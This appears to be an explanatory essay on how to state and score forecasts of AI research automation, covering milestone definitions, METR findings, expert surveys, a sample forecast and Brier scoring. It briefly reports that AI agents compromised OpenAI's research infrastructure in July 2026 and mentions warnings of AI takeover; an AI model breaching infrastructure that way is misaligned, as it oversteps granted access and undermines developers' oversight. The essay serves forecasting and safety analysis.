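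*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the group's revision of 10 November, describes the milestone in a third way, as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than lose its AI ones, even if it could have the world's best human team instead. This is closer to what matters, but no company has had to make that choice, so nobody can observe it.

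The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, has also changed the measurements it expects a milestone to require. In spring 2026, it reported that progress in agentic coding had been faster than it expected. Kokotajlo had thought an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years of human work, but he lowered this to one year after seeing how impressive Claude Opus 4.6 was. At one doubling every four months, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months. It is sensible to revise a threshold in response to evidence, but the old forecast should stay on record with its old threshold, so that readers can tell whether AI improved faster than expected or the threshold was lowered.

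None of the milestones is due yet, but one intermediate prediction can be compared with METR's findings. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI has made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it used to, which puts the company five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this was below 4% even in the most aggressive version of their forecasting model. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

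These forecasts look clearly wrong, but METR would not be surprised if the overall speedup were as low as 1.3. With AI responsible for 80% of that, its contribution would be a factor of about 1.23, and Greenblatt would have been right. The forecasters had not specified a judge or a margin of error, so a later measurement could still change which forecasts count as correct.

Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, and give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. They tried several methods of dating the superhuman researcher:

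| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Keeping only runs of their earlier model that match a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in "research taste", or skill at choosing what to investigate | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in researcher uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

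The dates differ by more than a year, although the methods use much of the same evidence. If the earliest estimate is right, February 2027 is too soon for most of the tests in this section to give a result.

All these forecasts assume that companies do not deliberately slow down much, and that condition needs a definition too. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In August it put new security restrictions on its Astra model. Computing power for that class of models fell by 59% in a week, but about 85% of the lost computing power went to other models. This was a slowdown if the definition counts restrictions, but total computing power hardly changed.

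### Goals that the forecaster judges

OpenAI's goal for September 2026 is one of the few forecasts in this field that have come due. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "plausible" that the company would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026).

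OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) declared the intern goal met "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no minimum success rate and no limit on human help. An agent that completed one such task in ten, or one that needed correction every hour, would arguably qualify.

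Fortune (2026) called the announcement an unusually detailed picture of how far automation has gone inside a leading company. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, and agents were succeeding at more of the tasks researchers gave them. But people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning was still a minimal part of the agents' work. Experiments per researcher reached a record, though OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown a lot.

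This evidence makes it plausible that OpenAI has something like a research intern. But the company chose the definition, collected the data and announced the result, so the evidence doesn't show that an independent judge would have agreed. The March 2028 goal has the same weakness. OpenAI also describes the future researcher as working under human supervision, so the company could meet its goal long before AI can build its own successor, which is what Clark's forecast requires.

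Outsiders can supply the fields a forecast is missing. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restated Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" in a form that could prove false, and gave that version a probability of about 6%. Greenblatt credits the company for making a prediction at all, but wishes the prediction had been more precise and had included intermediate steps, which would have let people check whether it was on course before its date arrived.

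### Conditional extrapolations

Cotra claims that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra expects by default that researchers will speed up further as the AI that helps them improves. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding supports the assumption that the acceleration will compound, but doesn't establish it.

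The claim depends on the acceleration compounding, so it could still be correct if there is no superintelligence by November 2027. That condition therefore needs its own test, with an earlier date. For example, the test could be whether Anthropic's best AECI score rises by more points between February and April 2027 than between November 2026 and January 2027. If it does not, the extrapolation's premise will have failed about six months before the final date.

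"Superintelligence" needs a definition as well. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) distinguishes six events that people may mean when they talk about AI timelines, including a system with particular capabilities, an impact on the physical world, AI taking over AI research, and a point of no return for human decisions. Christiano's 2018 criterion concerned economic growth, but he now warns of a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months. A takeover could happen before world output doubles, so his old criterion could still be unresolved when it does.

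Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, while Lifland and colleagues consider it likely. That is a small disagreement for this subject. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He also makes shorter-term predictions. By next year, he expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the online game store, and control robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed. These predictions are easier to judge than an intelligence explosion, but Kokotajlo could accept both, so testing them would do little to settle the dispute.

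### What people say when asked for numbers

Unlike individual forecasts, surveys can put the same question to many people. In August 2025, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects. The main question was whether effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

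Suppose, for example, that effective compute grew 12-fold a year during those six years, or about three-million-fold in total. Growing that much in two years would require 1,728-fold growth each year, which is three times the old rate on a logarithmic scale.

The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. The survey then asked them to suppose that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The medians rose to 20.5% and 18%, so most of the gap closed because the superforecasters raised their estimates. Supposing that AI succeeded on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks lasting about a day, changed the forecasts little, because many participants already expected AI to master it by 2027. A result is informative only if the forecasters disagree about what it implies or do not already expect it.

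Superforecasters and experts agreed about acceleration but disagreed about its effects. The survey also asked about four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year. The median superforecaster put the probability of each below 0.5%, while the median expert put it above 18%. The gap remained even when both groups assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration.

The medians are fragile because there were only 18 participants, and on several questions their answers differed by several orders of magnitude. Some participants also seem to have understood the concepts differently. METR had defined effective compute fairly carefully, allowing developers about three months to adapt the earlier model's algorithms to more compute. But a hypothetical panel of experts would decide whether two very different models perform equally well, by comparing their economic value. Someone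 would have to convene that panel to resolve the forecast.

Summaries of the survey have already made its question less precise. Cunningham and colleagues describe it as a tripling of the growth rate by 2029, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as six years of advancement in two, sometime "in the next few years". A tripling that began in mid-2028 would fit Cunningham and colleagues' description but would not satisfy METR's question, which requires a full two-year period starting no later than January 2027.

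The choice of baseline also matters. In Epoch AI's fit, the best models gained about 8 ECI points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 afterwards. A pace of 24 points a year would be three times the earlier rate but only about one and a half times the later one. If ECI points track the logarithm of effective compute, and progress from 2018 to 2022 was about as slow as in 2023, 24 points a year for two years would meet the condition in the survey's question. Most people comparing that pace with 2025's would call it a much smaller acceleration.

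For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of the 182 people they had invited, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had worked at one before, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Twenty named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven people mentioned limits on compute and five mentioned limits on data. Academics were more sceptical than people at the companies.

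These counts are weak evidence of how common each view is. The sample was not random, ten participants came through personal networks or recommendations, and Claude classified participants' positions for several of the results. The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI building better AI ever faster, "resulting in exponential growth in AI capabilities". On several measures, capabilities are already growing exponentially, so two people could agree that an explosion is possible but expect very different growth curves.

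The most useful answers concerned milestones, which came up in 22 of the interviews. One researcher suggested a 40-hour task time horizon, perhaps five doublings away. METR's November 2026 update included a model that can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, so AI reached that milestone about 14 months after the interviews. Another participant proposed a tenfold researcher uplift. Cotra estimates that AI has already reached this at Anthropic, but Kwa's estimate, based on code from the second quarter, was far lower, at about 2.5. Only the time horizon had a published method of measurement, although both milestones sounded equally precise.

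### A complete forecast

The following forecast is about whether progress at Anthropic will speed up again, as it did in late 2025. One speedup could be a one-time gain from a new training method, but if progress is compounding, another should follow. The probability is only an illustration.

| Field | Wording |
|---|---|
| Developer | Anthropic |
| Quantity | ECI points gained per year: the slope of a straight line through every Anthropic model that sets a new company record, dated by its announcement |
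| Index version | The ECI as Epoch AI publishes it on 31 December 2026, with the difficulty and slope of every benchmark frozen. New benchmarks may join if enough models have scores on both old and new ones, but they may not change the old values |
| Baseline | 1 November 2025 to 31 December 2026 |
| Forecast period | 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2028 |
| Threshold | A slope at least 1.5 times the baseline slope |
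| Compute condition | For every tenfold by which a model's training compute exceeds the baseline trend, the judge subtracts 15 points from its score. The forecast is void if no estimate of training compute exists |
| Probability | 30% |
| Data and judge | Epoch AI's scores and compute estimates on 31 March 2029, applied by a judge whom both sides name before the period begins |
| Fallback | If Epoch AI retires the index, or fewer than four record-setting models in the period have usable scores, the judge compares doublings per year in METR's 50% time horizon, with the same dates and threshold. If METR has no estimates either, the forecast is void |
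| Result against it | A ratio below 1.5 makes it false. A ratio of 1.1 or less would also be strong evidence against compounding |

The baseline starts after the earlier break, so the speedup METR has already found can't make the forecast come true. The threshold leaves room for error in the slopes. If each slope can be off by 15% in either direction, an unchanged pace could produce a ratio as high as 1.15/0.85, or about 1.35, so error alone could meet a threshold of 1.2. A threshold of 3 would miss most accelerations that matter.

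If training compute grows faster than the baseline trend, the compute condition adjusts the scores instead of cancelling the forecast. For example, a score of 190 counts as 175 if the model was trained with ten times the compute that the trend implies. The adjustment uses Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that a tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points, which may be wrong for newer models. It also covers only training compute. If the forecast resolves true, that would establish that progress sped up by more than bigger training runs can explain, but faster hiring or more experiments could still be the cause. To attribute the speedup to AI, a forecaster would need a companion forecast, for instance about the results of a randomised trial inside the company.

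Freezing the index keeps its publisher from changing the scale halfway through, but makes it more likely that models will outgrow the tests. Anthropic notes that CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI can reproduce published research, went from a success rate of about 20% to saturation in fifteen months, which is shorter than the forecast period. METR's measure may not last either, since Kinniment and colleagues warn that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure. A speedup of 1.5 in ECI points also need not equal a speedup of 1.5 in doublings of the time horizon. A careful forecaster would therefore record a separate probability for the fallback, and another for the chance that the whole forecast is void.

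### Scoring the forecast

The Brier rule, a standard way of scoring probabilities, squares the difference between the probability p and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the forecast comes true and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

| Stated probability | Score if true | Score if false |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

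The forecast above therefore scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if progress speeds up enough and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if it does not. A void forecast gets no score.

Forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 30% and says so has an expected score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. Saying 10% to look sceptical, or 50% to look open-minded, raises it to 0.25.

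A single score is very weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, though. Take Erdil's 20%, and suppose that Kokotajlo's "more than 50%" means 60%. If AI surpasses every human expert before 2029, Erdil scores 0.64 and Kokotajlo 0.16. If not, the scores are 0.04 and 0.36. One of them will look much better, but events with a 20% chance happen often enough that a single one would prove little about Erdil's judgement. This is a practical reason to publish intermediate forecasts, provided that they are not all versions of the same question, since ten forecasts that all depend on whether one model is released in time provide little more evidence than one.

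The threshold also affects how much the outcome changes the estimated chance that progress compounds, which is separate from the forecaster's score. Suppose the ratio has an 80% chance of reaching 1.5 if progress compounds and a 10% chance if it does not. A forecaster who thinks compounding has a 29% chance should then give the forecast about 30%. If the ratio reaches 1.5, the chance of compounding rises to about 76%. If it does not, the chance falls to about 8%. If models were expected to pass the threshold whether or not progress compounds, the result would leave the 29% almost unchanged, however accurately the judge measured it.

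### Gaming the index

A published threshold also gives people a reason to influence the number. Participants in Field and colleagues' interviews saw this problem in proposed regulatory "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments. One said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it is meant to track. Forecasts have the same problem. A company can train its models for the benchmarks in an index, whereas a vague forecast such as "AI will transform research" is hard to game because it is hard to measure.

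Judges can guard against companies training for the test by keeping some benchmarks secret. Suppose the baseline pace is 20 points a year, and a company then gains 32 points a year on the benchmarks named in the forecast but only 22 on similar ones it has never seen. The slope ratio is 1.6 on the named benchmarks and 1.1 on the secret ones, so the company has probably trained for the test. If the forecast specifies that the judge will use the lower ratio, such training no longer helps. However, secret benchmarks are expensive to write, and a company could see the questions each time one is run through its servers.

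Companies may also want to appear slower, because a high number could oblige them to take precautions under their own safety policies, although before a share sale it might impress investors. The easiest way to appear slower is to keep the best model inside the company. Of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected companies to release them. The most common reason for secrecy was protecting a lead over competitors, and the most common reason for release was the need for revenue. The complete forecast above could miss a real increase, because Anthropic could double its internal pace and publish nothing that shows it.

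### Judging secret data

A forecast about internal models needs a judge with access to them. METR's work at Anthropic offers a partial precedent. Anthropic could remove non-public information from the published assessment, but METR kept the right to disclose any removals and to say whether any finding depended significantly on the removed information. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Under a similar agreement, a judge could announce whether a forecast came true without publishing the scores.

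People with access to the evidence can still disagree about it, as METR's doubts about Anthropic's early warning threshold show. The parties to a forecast therefore have to agree in advance whose reading is final, and what happens if the evidence supports both readings. One option is to resolve an unclear case as a probability. If a judge is 70% confident that the threshold was met, the forecast gets 70% of its score for "true" plus 30% of its score for "false". The 30% forecast would then score 0.7 × 0.49 + 0.3 × 0.09, or 0.37.

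Companies already make forecasts that outsiders could score. The material Anthropic showed METR included predictions of a future model's results, according to the assessment as Mowshowitz quotes it. A company could put such predictions in a file and publish the file's cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that reveals nothing about the contents but would no longer match if anyone changed them. Two years later, when the numbers had lost most of their commercial value, it could publish the file. The company would have to commit to publishing every file, because otherwise it could make several predictions and reveal only the most accurate one.
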